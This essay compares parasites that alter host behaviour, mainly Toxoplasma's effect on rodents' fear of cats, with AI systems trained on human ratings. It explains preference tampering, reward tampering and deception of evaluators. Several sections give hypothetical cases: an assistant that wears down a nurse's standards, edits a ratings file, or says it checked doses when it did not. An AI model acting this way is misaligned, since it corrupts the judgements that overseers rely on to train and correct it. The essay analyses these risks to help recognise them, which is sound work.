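# Parasites that change host behaviour, and AI systems that could change their evaluators' preferences

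## What counts as manipulation, in a host or in an evaluator

Host manipulation is a change in an animal's behaviour that a parasite causes and that evolved because it helps the parasite survive or spread. The best-known candidate is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats and seems to make rats and mice less afraid of them. A related change could occur in the people who evaluate AI systems. Developers train many of these systems on people's ratings of their output, and a system trained this way could earn better ratings either by producing what its raters want or by changing what they want.

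A host's or evaluator's behaviour may change after contact with a parasite or AI system in a way that benefits the parasite or system. That alone does not establish manipulation. Illness and the use of any new tool also change behaviour, and some of these changes will happen to benefit the parasite or system. Distinguishing manipulation from a side effect requires showing whether natural selection or training produced the change because of that benefit. Biologists have argued about this for some fifty years, so their terms and tests are a good place to start.

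### Parasites that need a predator

Many parasites live in more than one kind of animal. Wise de Valdez explains in *Behavioral Parasitology* that the immature parasite lives in an intermediate host and reaches sexual maturity in a definitive host. Often the parasite can reach the definitive host only if that host eats the intermediate one, which biologists call trophic transmission.

*Toxoplasma* follows this pattern. According to the American public-health agency CDC, an infected cat sheds large numbers of egg-like oocysts in its faeces, usually for one to three weeks. The oocysts become infective after one to five days in the open. A rodent or bird swallows them with soil, water or plants, and the parasite forms cysts in its nerve and muscle tissue. A cat completes the cycle by eating the animal.

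According to the adaptive manipulation hypothesis, a parasite in this position benefits when its host is easier to catch, so natural selection favours parasites that cause this change. Biologists had suggested the idea by the 1930s, but Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, credits John Holmes and William Bethel with the first thorough statement of it, in 1972. The selection is stronger the more the parasite needs the predator. *Toxoplasma* can also clone itself in other animals and pass from mother to offspring, and Zimmer (2013), in *The Great Puppet-Master Debate*, reports that a group of Australian parasitologists therefore expected only weak selection for manipulation. The geneticist Michael Eisen replied that a parasite with so little use for cats would hardly have kept so much genetic machinery for sex.

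### Illness, defence and coincidence

Infected animals are often sick, and sickness can change behaviour without benefiting the host or the parasite. Wise de Valdez tested this on mosquito larvae carrying mermithids, worms that grow until they fill much of the larva and kill it when they leave. Infected larvae moved less, which could protect the worm by attracting fewer predators. But when she added a predatory mosquito larva, it ate infected and uninfected larvae at equal rates, which suggests that the reduced movement was a side effect of infection. A clearer example, from the critics in Zimmer's article, is *Eimeria*, another single-celled parasite. It also removes mice's fear of cats, although it spreads from mouse to mouse and doesn't need cats.

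A side effect of infection is much harder to recognise when it also benefits the parasite. Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, discusses *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives inside paper wasps. Infected workers desert their nests and gather in places where the parasite can mate. Starks's laboratory inserted a two-millimetre sterile nylon thread into one worker from each of 13 nests, and handled a second worker from each nest in the same way but without inserting a thread. Six of the 13 implanted wasps deserted, compared with one of the 13 controls. The sample is small, and Starks offers the result as an illustration. Nylon secretes nothing, so desertion, the first step of the "zombie" sequence, may need no signal from a parasite. Starks uses the term "passive manipulation" for cases like this, where infection triggers a response that the host already had and the parasite benefits.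 Under the strict definition, this counts as host manipulation only once selection has shaped the parasite to provoke, prolong or refine that response.

In other cases the host is defending itself. Bumblebees carrying the larvae of a parasitoid fly, whose young kill the host they grow in, stay outside the hive and seek out cold places. In an experiment that Wise de Valdez cites, bees that did so lived longer and contained fewer fully developed parasitoids than bees kept warm.

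A host's best response to infection may look just like manipulation. In *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of a young fish with a parasite that only drains energy. For every combination of body length, stored energy and food supply, the model finds the hormone levels that give the fish its best chance of reaching adulthood. The infected fish did best with more of the hormones for appetite, growth and metabolism. It foraged more, grew faster and took more risks, and predators caught it more often. These are usual signs of manipulation, and several of the changes raised the parasite's fitness, but the modelled parasite had no way to manipulate its host. The model shows that a benefit to the parasite is not enough to establish manipulation, though it does not show that real fish behave this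 way for this reason. For *Toxoplasma*, the review *Toxoplasma on the Brain* likewise includes the rodent's immune response, and risks taken to meet a higher demand for energy, among the possible causes of behaviour changes in infected rodents.

Finally, the infection may not have caused the behaviour. Bold or restless animals cover more ground and meet more parasites, so the infected animals may have been prone to risk before they were infected. In *Parasite infection and host personality*, wild-caught sticklebacks with the parasite *Glugea anomala* were more social than uninfected fish, but this comparison cannot show whether the infection or the sociability came first. Researchers can address this by testing healthy animals, infecting a random half, and testing them all again. Gao, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Host Personality Traits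 and Parasitic Infection*, found such a before-and-after design with controls in only 4 of 54 studies. Random infection rules out coincidence but not illness or defence, because a randomly infected animal still falls ill and defends itself.

### Poulin's four criteria

Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago, proposed a stricter standard in his 1995 review *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*. He objected that researchers were calling changes adaptive on intuition, and set out four conditions:

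1. The change must be complex.
2. It must show signs of purposive design, that is, a close fit between what the host does and the function the change is supposed to serve.
3. It is more likely to be an adaptation if it has arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites.
4. It must raise the fitness of the host or of the parasite.

Some published examples were very complex and well suited to their presumed function. But most were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did, and for most of these, nobody had shown a gain in fitness. Few met more than two of the conditions.

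The fitness condition is hard to meet because a change in behaviour that looks useful to the parasite may not benefit it. Zimmer describes a tapeworm that alternates between beetles and rats. Infected beetles spend more time in the open, where rats should find them easily, but infection did not raise a beetle's odds of dying.

The fourth condition accepts a benefit to either party, so the four together can distinguish an adaptation from an accident without showing whether it is the host's or the parasite's. The fish in Jensen and colleagues' model would satisfy the fourth condition through benefits to both parties. To attribute a change to the parasite, a researcher also needs evidence that the parasite contributes to it. Starks proposes comparing infected wasps with three other groups: wasps given an implant, sham controls (handled in the same way but given no implant), and healthy wasps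 that leave their nests naturally. Starks also proposes separately applying the parasite's secretions without an implant.

### How ratings train a model

In AI, training takes the place of natural selection. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developers then collect several answers to the same request and ask evaluators which is best. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much an evaluator would like an answer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some variants skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly using the evaluators' choices.

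An evaluator is anyone or anything whose judgements decide how a system is trained, or whether it is selected or kept in use. Evaluators include paid raters, users who press a thumbs-up button, and customers who choose which assistant to keep paying for. Developers also use language models as judges, because models are cheaper and faster than people. A model judge has preferences at least in the sense that it consistently ranks some answers above others. Those rankings can shift when developers retrain it, for instance on text from the system it judges.

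### Preference tampering and its neighbours

An induced preference shift is any change in an evaluator's preferences that an AI system causes, whatever the reason. It is preference tampering if it raises the system's score and happens for that reason. This can come about in two ways. If changing the evaluator's preferences leads to higher scores, training may reinforce the behaviour that changed them, without any planning by the system. A capable system may also work out that changing the preferences would raise its score, and plan to do so.

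In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define such incentives precisely. They say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the system observes. They draw this as a diagram with arrows running from the system's decisions, through the world, to its reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If developers fit a reward model once and then freeze it, a later change in users' tastes cannot affect the score, so no path runs through those tastes. Refitting the reward model every month on fresh ratings creates such a path. The path shows only that the incentive is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether a real system responds to it.

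Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid and earns a reward equal to the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent could tamper with the reward function by altering the program so that rocks count as diamonds, or with the function's input by feeding the program false information about what lies in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming", where a system exploits a badly chosen reward rule without tampering with it. Their category would include social-media algorithms if, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested, these influence users' emotions to collect more likes. A separate name for changes in the evaluator is useful in practice because engineers can lock a program or a file of scores away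 from the system, but a rater has to read the system's output to rate it.

Suppose an assistant summarises hospital letters, and a nurse rates each summary from 1 to 7. At first she marks a summary down if it omits the doctor's doubts. After months of smooth, confident summaries, she finds such doubts tiresome and gives a 6 to a summary that omits them, where she would once have given a 4. If training kept the confident style because her marks rose in this way, the assistant has tampered with her preferences.

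If the assistant had instead opened the ratings file and changed a 4 to a 6, that would have been reward tampering. The nurse's opinion would not have changed, and asking her would reveal that it differed from the recorded rating.

Deception changes the nurse's beliefs. Suppose a summary states that the dose matches the prescription when the assistant never compared them. The nurse still wants doses to be checked, and she gives the summary a 6 because she thinks this one was. If a colleague tells her the truth, she lowers the mark. After preference tampering, she can know everything about the summary and still give it a 6.

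The assistant may also please the evaluator without changing her preferences. If she has always liked bullet points, it may learn to use them. This can still do harm, for instance if she has always had a weakness for flattery, but because her preferences haven't changed, the remedy lies in how developers use her ratings.

Legitimate persuasion also changes what she wants. The assistant might point out that short summaries have left out patients' allergies and name three letters where she can check this, after which she prefers longer summaries. This differs from tampering because she can test the reasons herself, and because the assistant would have given them even if longer summaries earned it lower marks. The distinction is not sharp, however, because training on ratings will tend to keep true arguments that raise scores and discard those that lower them. A system might therefore change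 an evaluator's preferences a great deal without making any false statements.

The biologists' rival explanations also apply to the nurse. The confident style may have changed her taste as a side effect, with training favouring that style for some other reason. She may have relaxed her standards herself to get through a growing pile of letters. Or, if the evidence comes from a team of raters, the ones who disliked confident summaries may have left.

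### The size of a change

Studies of hosts and of evaluators measure very different things, such as seconds spent near a smell or points on a rating scale. To compare them, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

*d* = (mean of exposed group − mean of unexposed group) / standard deviation within groups

If uninfected rats spend an average of 40 seconds near cat odour and infected rats 50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds within each group, then *d* = (50 − 40) / 20 = 0.5. If the times follow a bell curve, an infected rat picked at random will stay longer than an uninfected one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if infection had no effect. The two groups mostly overlap, so even a real effect of this size is a poor guide to how any one animal will behave. *d* is also 0.5 if raters who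 have used an assistant score confident answers half a point higher on average than raters who have not, and the standard deviation within each group is one point.

The sign of an effect matters as much as its size. Poulin's 2000 paper used a measure closely related to *d* that corrects for small samples. He took absolute values to measure how much behaviour changed, so a host that became bolder counted the same as one that became more timid. Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, kept the sign, with positive values for changes that should make a host easier prey. Across 207 studies of parasitic worms, the overall *d* was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.82. Hafer-Hahmann included any change that could plausibly help transmission by altering the host's risk of predation, because researchers still disagree about how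 to tell true manipulation from side effects. The 0.46 therefore measures how far behaviour moved in the direction that should help the parasite, whether through manipulation or as a side effect.

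## Toxoplasma in rats and mice: lost fear of cats, or lost fear in general?

Laboratory rats avoid the smell of cat urine even when their ancestors have not met a cat for hundreds of generations. Since the 1990s biologists have compared how rodents with and without *Toxoplasma* infections respond to cat odour, and much of the case that the parasite manipulates its hosts depends on these comparisons.

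The work began at Oxford, where Joanne Webster had planned a doctorate on leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that rats spread, but found little of it in the local wild rats. Webster recalls in *Who makes the decisions?* (2025) that about 35 per cent of them had antibodies to *Toxoplasma*, and that many looked perfectly healthy. The proportion was the same in a captive colony that had lived for about three years without direct exposure to cats. Mother rats had probably passed the parasite to their young, which supports the sceptics' point in Zimmer's article that *Toxoplasma* can persist for some time without cats.

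Webster filmed rats overnight in outdoor pens and found that infected ones were more active, both among wild rats with natural infections and among experimental rats whose exposure to parasites she controlled. Restless rats catching more parasites therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Cats notice moving objects more readily than still ones, and one would expect a sick rat to move less. Webster, Brunton and MacDonald (1994), in *Effect of Toxoplasma gondii upon neophobic behaviour in wild brown rats*, then tested four groups of wild rats, two with unfamiliar foods, smells and containers and two with traps. Infected rats were less wary in three of the four groups, though they may have been bolder before they were infected. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (1995), in *Parasite-altered behaviour*, studied a colony of 36 rats that competed freely for food and mates. They found that infected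 rats explored new objects more but had the same social rank and mating success as the others.

These results already show why researchers later disagreed. Infection did not change demanding social behaviour, which is hard to explain if the animals were generally ill. But infected animals also moved about more and were less wary of new things, and neither is a change in their fear of cats.

### The experiment with four odours

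Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, tested that fear directly by putting rats in individual open-topped pens two metres square. A nest box in each corner held one of four odours: the rat's own soiled bedding, fresh woodchips with water, woodchips with cat urine, and woodchips with rabbit urine. They moved the odours between tests so that they would not mistake a rat's preference for a corner for a preference for an odour. They filmed through ten-hour nights and scored about 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected.

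Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat-scented areas. Infected rats, as a group, spent significantly more time there than an indifferent rat would. Berdoy and colleagues wrote that aversion had turned into attraction "in some cases", so the group result does not mean that every infected rat was attracted to the scent. They concluded that the parasite alters how a rat perceives the risk from cats but leaves its general health and other behaviour intact.

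That conclusion involves two kinds of specificity. The first concerns smell. Infected and uninfected rats responded alike to rabbit urine, so infection had not made rats approach any strange mammal. But rabbits don't eat rats, so this control cannot show whether infected rats had lost their fear of cats or of predators in general. Webster cites later experiments in which infection made no difference to rats' responses to the urine of dogs, mink and foxes. The second concerns which behaviours change. Webster counts the extra activity and the curiosity about new objects as specific too, because both should expose a rat to cats, whereas a change in social rank would not. A fairly general loss of caution would also meet this looser standard, and part of the disagreement since then has come from people using "specific" in different senses.

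### Support from other experiments

In *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific* (2007), Vyas, Kim and colleagues at Stanford released rats into a circular arena with bobcat urine in one quarter and rabbit urine in the opposite one. They divided each rat's time in the bobcat quarter by its total time in both quarters, so 0.5 means no preference. Ten uninfected rats averaged 0.345 and ten infected rats averaged 0.611. If the published margins are standard errors, the difference has a *d* of about 1.7, a very large effect.

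The attraction is less certain than the ratio suggests. Infected rats spent 16.6 per cent of their time in the bobcat quarter, compared with 10.4 per cent for uninfected rats, but only 9.9 per cent in the rabbit quarter, compared with 23.0 per cent. If they had spent as much time in the rabbit quarter as uninfected rats did, their ratio would have been about 0.42, which would show weaker avoidance but no attraction. Infected rats also stayed closer to the bobcat urine than uninfected rats over the whole trial, so the evidence for lost avoidance does not depend on the ratio. In mice the ratio rose from 0.144 to 0.435, which also falls short of attraction, although in two groups of five mice the infected ones preferred the side of a box that held a worn cat collar.

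Vyas and colleagues also tested whether infection reduced other kinds of fear, which share much of the same brain circuitry. Infected rats were no less anxious than uninfected rats in an open arena. They learned to fear a tone that came before a foot shock, and later unlearned that fear, at the normal rate. Infected mice were as wary of food with a new smell as uninfected mice, whereas the infected wild rats at Oxford had been less wary. These results support a loss of fear specific to cats.

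In a less noticed result from the same paper, the cat odour came from a towel and a collar that a cat had used, and infected rats avoided it almost completely, as uninfected rats did (ratios of 0.075 and 0.056, with five rats in each group). The towel and collar were evidently more frightening than the urine. If infection removes the fear of a faint trace of cat but not of a strong one, an infected rat might wander into a cat's territory and still flee from the cat.

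In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) looked for the change in the brain by exposing infected and uninfected male rats, nine to a group, to either bobcat urine or a female in heat behind a perforated divider. They then counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In infected rats, cat urine raised activity in the posterodorsal medial amygdala, a region involved in approaching mates, to about the level that the female produced in uninfected rats. House and colleagues inferred that the infected rats felt something like sexual attraction to the smell. The cell counts alone don't show this, because the region also responds to other social odours. A part of the hypothalamus that drives defence was more active in infected rats than in uninfected ones, so infection had not switched off the fear response.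 These results suggest two competing impulses, which would fit with rats avoiding strong cat odour but tolerating weak cat odour.

Kaushik, Knowles and Webster (2014), in *What makes a feline fatal in Toxoplasma gondii's fatal feline attraction?*, gave rats a choice between urine from domestic cats and urine from cheetahs or pumas. Infected rats spent more time than uninfected ones near both kinds of cat odour, and they preferred the odour of the wild cats. According to Webster, they also moved more slowly there, as if exploring. She suggests the parasite may have a longer shared history with wild cats, or that wild cats may be better hosts. The urine of a large carnivore may also just smell stronger, and a comparison between cats cannot show how the rats would respond to other predators, such as wolves.

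The most surprising of the supporting results appeared in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion* (Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues, 2013), from a Berkeley group that included Michael Eisen, who had defended the manipulation hypothesis in Zimmer's article. To avoid the brain disease that the usual laboratory strains cause in mice, the group used a mild strain and an engineered one, weakened so that mice could survive it, with ten male mice in each group. Each mouse spent an hour in the dark in a small enclosure with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end. Uninfected mice kept away from the bobcat urine. None of the infected mice did, whether they were tested three weeks, two months or four months after infection. Yet in the brains of mice given the weakened strain, Ingram and colleagues could detect neither the parasite nor any continuing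 inflammation, although the parasite had been present for a time in the first three weeks. Whatever changed these mice seems to have acted early and had a permanent effect.

This makes it harder to attribute the lost aversion to ongoing illness. Rabbit was the only other odour tested, so the result doesn't help show whether the mice had lost only their fear of cats or fear in general.

### Foxes, guinea pigs and a sleeping rat

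Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, investigated whether infected mice lose their fear of cats or their fear in general. In Geneva, they gave male mice a long series of tests between one and two months after infection. One test used an arena with a dark hideaway and an exposed compartment containing bobcat urine. Infected mice were clearly drawn to the exposed compartment, as the earlier experiments would predict.

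The result changed when a second arena gave the mice four chambers to choose from, containing bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea-pig urine and bedding from the mouse's own cage. Uninfected mice mostly stayed with their own bedding. Infected mice left it more readily and spent more time with the guinea-pig and fox odours, but showed no special interest in the bobcat urine. In a third test, Boillat and colleagues laid an anaesthetised rat in the exposed compartment. Rats prey on mice, but *Toxoplasma* cannot reproduce sexually in rats. Uninfected mice stayed in the hideaway, while infected mice spent more time out with the rat.

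Other tests also suggested that the change was not limited to fear of cats. Infected mice spent longer on the open arms of a raised maze, kept exploring a new arena after uninfected mice had lost interest, and walked up to an experimenter's gloved hand and touched it. Given a choice between another mouse and an object, uninfected mice preferred the mouse, while infected mice had no preference. Infected mice remembered objects normally, so forgetting did not explain their continued exploration.

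These results challenge the claim that infection removes only the fear of cats, but they do replicate the loss of that fear, since infected mice stopped avoiding bobcat urine when it was the only predator odour on offer. The four-chamber test is the weaker part of the challenge because uninfected mice visited the bobcat, fox and guinea-pig chambers about equally, so they showed little fear of predators for an infection to remove. The extra visits to the fox odour may therefore reflect only a greater readiness to leave home. The test with the rat does not have this weakness, since uninfected mice plainly feared the rat.

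Rats and mice may differ, which could reconcile this with the rats that lost their fear of cats but not of dogs, mink and foxes. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, argue that the effects are narrow in outbred rats and with mild strains, and broad in inbred mice that receive virulent type I strains and become very ill. That may be right in general, but it does not explain the Geneva results, which Tong and colleagues list among the type I studies, because Boillat and colleagues used ME49, a type II strain. The more recent evidence from rats is weak. *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* describes infected rats that spent more time near cat urine than dog urine, but the averages were 37 and 26, with a spread of about 17 around each, and the groups had only six rats each.

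Boillat and colleagues point out that a general loss of caution could still be an adaptation. A bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch, and if a fox or another mammal eats it instead, the parasite can clone itself in the new host. The argument is reasonable, but it gives up the specificity to cats that had made the case for manipulation so persuasive. Poulin's condition of purposive design requires a close fit between the change in behaviour and the parasite's needs. A loss of fear of cats alone would meet that condition, but general boldness fits only loosely, and even *Eimeria*, which doesn't depend on cats, makes mice less afraid of them.

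### A reversal, and results that do not line up

In late 2014, builders started work across the road from a university animal facility in Singapore. Ajai Vyas had by then moved his laboratory from Stanford to the university, and his group was testing infected rats in the facility. *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals* (Abdulai-Saiku, Hegde and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. In a first experiment, seven infected female rats spent about 12 percentage points less of their time near bobcat urine than eight uninfected ones, so infection appeared to have made them more afraid. The difference was large (*d* = 0.95) but uncertain, because there were so few rats. If infection had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about one experiment in ten (*p* = 0.098).

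The group therefore ran a second experiment with nine infected and ten uninfected rats, in a circular arena closer to the original design. Infected rats again spent less time near the cat odour (*d* = 1.24, *p* = 0.015). Researchers at the same facility had earlier found the usual loss of fear in the same strain of rat, and they found it again in females after the construction ended. The effect of separating pups from their mothers also reversed during the construction. Separation normally makes pups anxious as adults, but in this period it made them less anxious.

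The infection seemed to have an effect, but the opposite of the one the manipulation hypothesis predicts. Abdulai-Saiku and colleagues suspect that the construction caused the reversal, perhaps through vibration or sound too low or too high for people to hear. This remains a guess, because nobody planned the disturbance or assigned some rats to a quiet building. Whether or not they are right, the results are a problem for the hypothesis. If building work can reverse the effect, its direction depends on surroundings that most papers do not describe, and wild rats live with plenty of disturbance. If the building work was irrelevant, an experienced laboratory can obtain large effects of opposite sign with groups of seven to ten animals.

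Reviews of the wider literature also found inconsistent results. Worth, Thompson and Lymbery (2014), in *Reevaluating the evidence for Toxoplasma gondii-induced behavioural changes in rodents*, tabulated experiments on coordination, learning, memory, movement, anxiety, response to novelty and aversion to cat odour, and found no consistent direction or size of effect. The experiments differed in strains, host species, sexes and methods, and real effects that depended on these would also look inconsistent. The review is not a failed replication or a reversal, because it covers many outcomes, and it does not show that infection has no effect.

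Worth and colleagues particularly doubted that the tests measure what their names suggest. The Geneva experiments later produced an example. Infected mice looked less anxious on the raised maze, because they ventured onto the open arms, but more anxious in an open arena, because they avoided the centre. Closer observation showed that in the arena they were rearing and sniffing along the walls. The arena test alone would have suggested that infection increases fear.

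Some studies are failed replications in the ordinary sense. Johnson and Koshy (2020), in *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans*, cite four papers that report no effect of infection on at least one measure of fear. But the papers don't divide cleanly into positive and negative, because most of the studies that found an effect on behaviour also found no effect on something else. The 2007 Stanford paper appears on both lists because of the towel and collar.

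### Testosterone

Biologists have proposed three main ways in which the infection could change behaviour, and each leads to different predictions. In the first, *Toxoplasma* invades the testes of male rats and increases their production of testosterone. According to Vyas's group, the testosterone then acts on the medial amygdala, where House and colleagues had seen cat odour raise activity in infected rats. There it makes neurons that normally respond to the scent of females produce more vasopressin, a signalling molecule. The rats would then approach the smell of a cat instead of fleeing from it.

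If this is right, testosterone in the medial amygdala alone should reduce fear without any parasite. In *Testosterone Acts Within the Medial Amygdala of Rats to Reduce Innate Fear*, Singh, Hari Dass and colleagues (2020) castrated uninfected rats and used implanted pumps to deliver testosterone or a placebo to that region. After 12 days, the rats given testosterone still avoided bobcat urine, but less than the others did (*d* = 1.19). Their anxiety in an open arena did not change. This is good evidence that testosterone can reduce fear of cat odour specifically, but it does not show that the parasite works this way.

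The second prediction is that removing the testes should restore the fear. In earlier work the group had castrated rats before infecting them, which left open whether the loss of testosterone had changed the infection itself. This time Singh and colleagues waited at least six weeks after infection before castrating the rats. The infected castrates avoided cat urine slightly more than uninfected castrates, by about four percentage points (*d* = 1.00). But all the rats in this experiment were castrated, and Singh and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the comparison with intact rats. The result would have been much more convincing if they had tested infected intact males at the same time, because the same laboratory had seen infection increase fear in intact females during the building work.

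Females are also the main difficulty for the theory, because they too lose their aversion in several experiments, despite having no testes. Tong and colleagues, who include Vyas, list this as an unanswered question.

### Inflammation

On the second account, the behaviour is a by-product of the immune system's prolonged response to the parasite in the brain. Boillat and colleagues found larger behavioural changes in mice with more cysts and higher levels of inflammatory signals. Mice that received weakened strains, and so had few cysts, behaved much like uninfected mice. So did mice infected with *Neospora caninum*, a close relative that reproduces sexually in dogs. The cysts were scattered and not concentrated in the regions that process fear of predators, whereas Vyas and colleagues had found about twice the usual density in the amygdala.

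Cysts and inflammation rose together in the Geneva study, so it could not show which of them mattered. Johnson and Koshy describe an experiment that partly separated the two by giving the drug guanabenz to two strains of infected mice. In both strains, the drug reduced inflammation and corrected behavioural changes caused by infection, but the number of cysts fell in one strain and rose in the other. Behaviour therefore changed with inflammation, not with the number of cysts. However, the main behavioural change was overactivity, and the loss of fear of cats may have a different cause.

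Ingram and colleagues' mice still ignored the smell of bobcat when their brains were no longer inflamed, which seems to count against inflammation as the explanation. Johnson and Koshy nevertheless count the result in favour of inflammation, because the weakened strain had provoked an immune response earlier. Both readings are possible if a brief inflammation can do lasting damage. The experiment does rule out the idea that inflammation or parasites must be present at the time of the test for the change to appear.

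### Dopamine, and the 2025 experiment

The third account gives the parasite the most direct role. *Toxoplasma* has two genes for an enzyme that turns the amino acid tyrosine into L-DOPA, which cells convert into dopamine, a signalling molecule involved in motivation and reward. Some studies have found more dopamine in infected mice. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, prevented the behavioural changes in infected rats. But it also acts against the parasite in cell cultures, so it may have worked by blocking the receptors or by acting on the parasite.

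Deleting the genes for the enzyme is a better test. Three studies compared ordinary parasites with parasites that lacked one of the two genes, and found the same changes in behaviour or brain chemistry with either kind. Johnson and Koshy concluded that these studies had "laid this theory to rest". However, the other gene remained active, and researchers cannot simply delete it too, because the parasite cannot live without it.

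Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, approached the question from the other side and gave the parasite more of the enzyme. The group, which includes Webster, compared five sets of rats:

| Group | Rats | Engineered parasite? | Enzyme level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 24 | no parasite | none from the parasite |
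| Unmodified parasite | 23 | no | normal |
| Engineered control | 12 | yes | not raised |
| Medium line | 11 | yes | raised |
| High line | 15 | yes | raised further |

Six weeks after infection, each rat spent two and a half hours alone in a pen one metre square, with the same four kinds of odour as in the 2000 study. Software tracked its movements, so no observer had to judge them.

Among the engineered lines, the share of time rats spent in the cat-scented zone rose with the level of the enzyme. Uninfected rats spent the smallest share there, followed by rats with the engineered control, the medium line and the high line. Rats with the high line differed clearly from all three other groups, and those with the medium line differed clearly from uninfected rats. Rats normally hurry through a cat-scented area, but those with the high line did not, and they covered more ground inside the zone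 than uninfected rats. Speed did not follow the same order exactly, as rats with the medium line moved slightly faster in the zone than those with the engineered control. Infection did not affect how often rats entered the zone. That depended only on sex, with females entering about twice as often as males.

The rats with the unmodified parasite fit this sequence poorly. They spent the most time in the cat zone, although their parasite made only the normal amount of enzyme. If the enzyme were the main cause, the high line should have had the strongest effect. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the engineering itself, which reduces vigour in many microbes. Their engineered control supports this explanation, because it also had a weaker effect than the unmodified parasite even though it made no extra enzyme. On this view, the engineered lines are comparable only with each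 other.

That is a sensible reading, but the case for dopamine then depends on three groups of 11 to 15 rats. If engineering can weaken a parasite, it may also weaken two engineered lines to different degrees, and a line that infected rats more vigorously would give the same trend as one with more enzyme. The trend is also sensitive to single animals. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues left three extreme observations out of the main analysis and report the results with them separately. One was a male with the engineered control that spent over 95 per cent of his time in the cat zone. Including him substantially raises that group's average, which should be the lowest among the infected rats. The researchers measured extra dopamine in cultured cells but not in the rats' brains. They acknowledge this, and claim only that the enzyme contributes to the change.

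To explain why the earlier studies with mice found nothing, Calvo-Urbano and colleagues argue that mice are a poor model. *Toxoplasma* reaches higher levels in the brains of mice than in those of rats, and many infected mice fall ill or die; some run in circles with their heads bent to one side. In one of the studies that deleted the gene, every infected mouse became sick, whereas none of the rats in the new experiment did. General sickness could hide a subtle change in behaviour. They add that one study gave the mice amphetamine, and that some of the mouse tests lasted only five to ten minutes, whereas earlier work with rats had put the minimum for a reliable result at two and a half hours.

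The point about sickness is reasonable, and it also applies to the Geneva experiments, where the most heavily infected mice changed the most. But supporters of the manipulation hypothesis regularly cite the Stanford and Berkeley experiments, in which infected mice lost their aversion to bobcat urine, so mouse results can't be dismissed only when they are unwelcome. The Berkeley mice showed this change in hour-long tests and had no lasting disease. Cats also eat mice, so if infection makes mice less cautious in general, that is part of what the parasite does in nature and not just a flaw in the model.

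The three explanations are compatible. An immune response can alter dopamine, and testosterone could matter in males while something else acts in females. None yet accounts for the whole pattern. Tracing the change to the parasite's own chemistry would be the strongest evidence that it is more than a side effect.

### Do cats catch more infected rodents?

All of these experiments measure where a rodent spends its time. The parasite benefits only if cats eat more of the infected rodents, and apparently no experiment has measured whether they do. Tong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether cats catch infected rodents more often, and Singh and colleagues said much the same in 2020. Such experiments haven't been done mainly for ethical reasons. Webster says that direct predation studies would obviously be unethical, and *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence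 of rat urine* calls such a comparison "ethically tenuous".

There is some indirect evidence. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* notes that infected rats are more likely to enter traps, and mentions consistent results from predation experiments with two related parasites, *Sarcocystis* and *Frenkelia*. But a trap is a new object with food in it, so a rat may enter one out of curiosity or hunger while being just as afraid of cats.

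The evidence closest to real predation comes from a field comparison. *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* reports that 11.1 per cent of water voles caught by cats carried the parasite, compared with none of those caught in traps. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.018). However, the trapped voles came from other places and times, and infection varies with both. Cats also shed the parasite where they hunt, so voles living near cats are more likely both to become infected and to be eaten, even if infection doesn't change their behaviour. A fair comparison would need infected and uninfected voles from the same place and season.

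The evidence is therefore strongest that infection often changes how rats and mice behave. Experiments at Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley and Geneva have all found that infected rodents lose some of their avoidance of cat urine, although most of the rat experiments come from two connected groups, around Webster and around Vyas. A loss specific to cats is plausible in rats but doubtful in mice. The claim that this loss sends more parasites into cats is still an inference from how rodents respond to a few drops of urine, and the rats that fled from a used cat collar are a reason to treat it with caution.

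## Toxoplasma in people and in wild animals

Researchers can't infect a random half of their human volunteers with *Toxoplasma*, as they can with rats, so they compare people who have antibodies to the parasite with people who don't. About a third of the world's population carries it, mostly without noticing.

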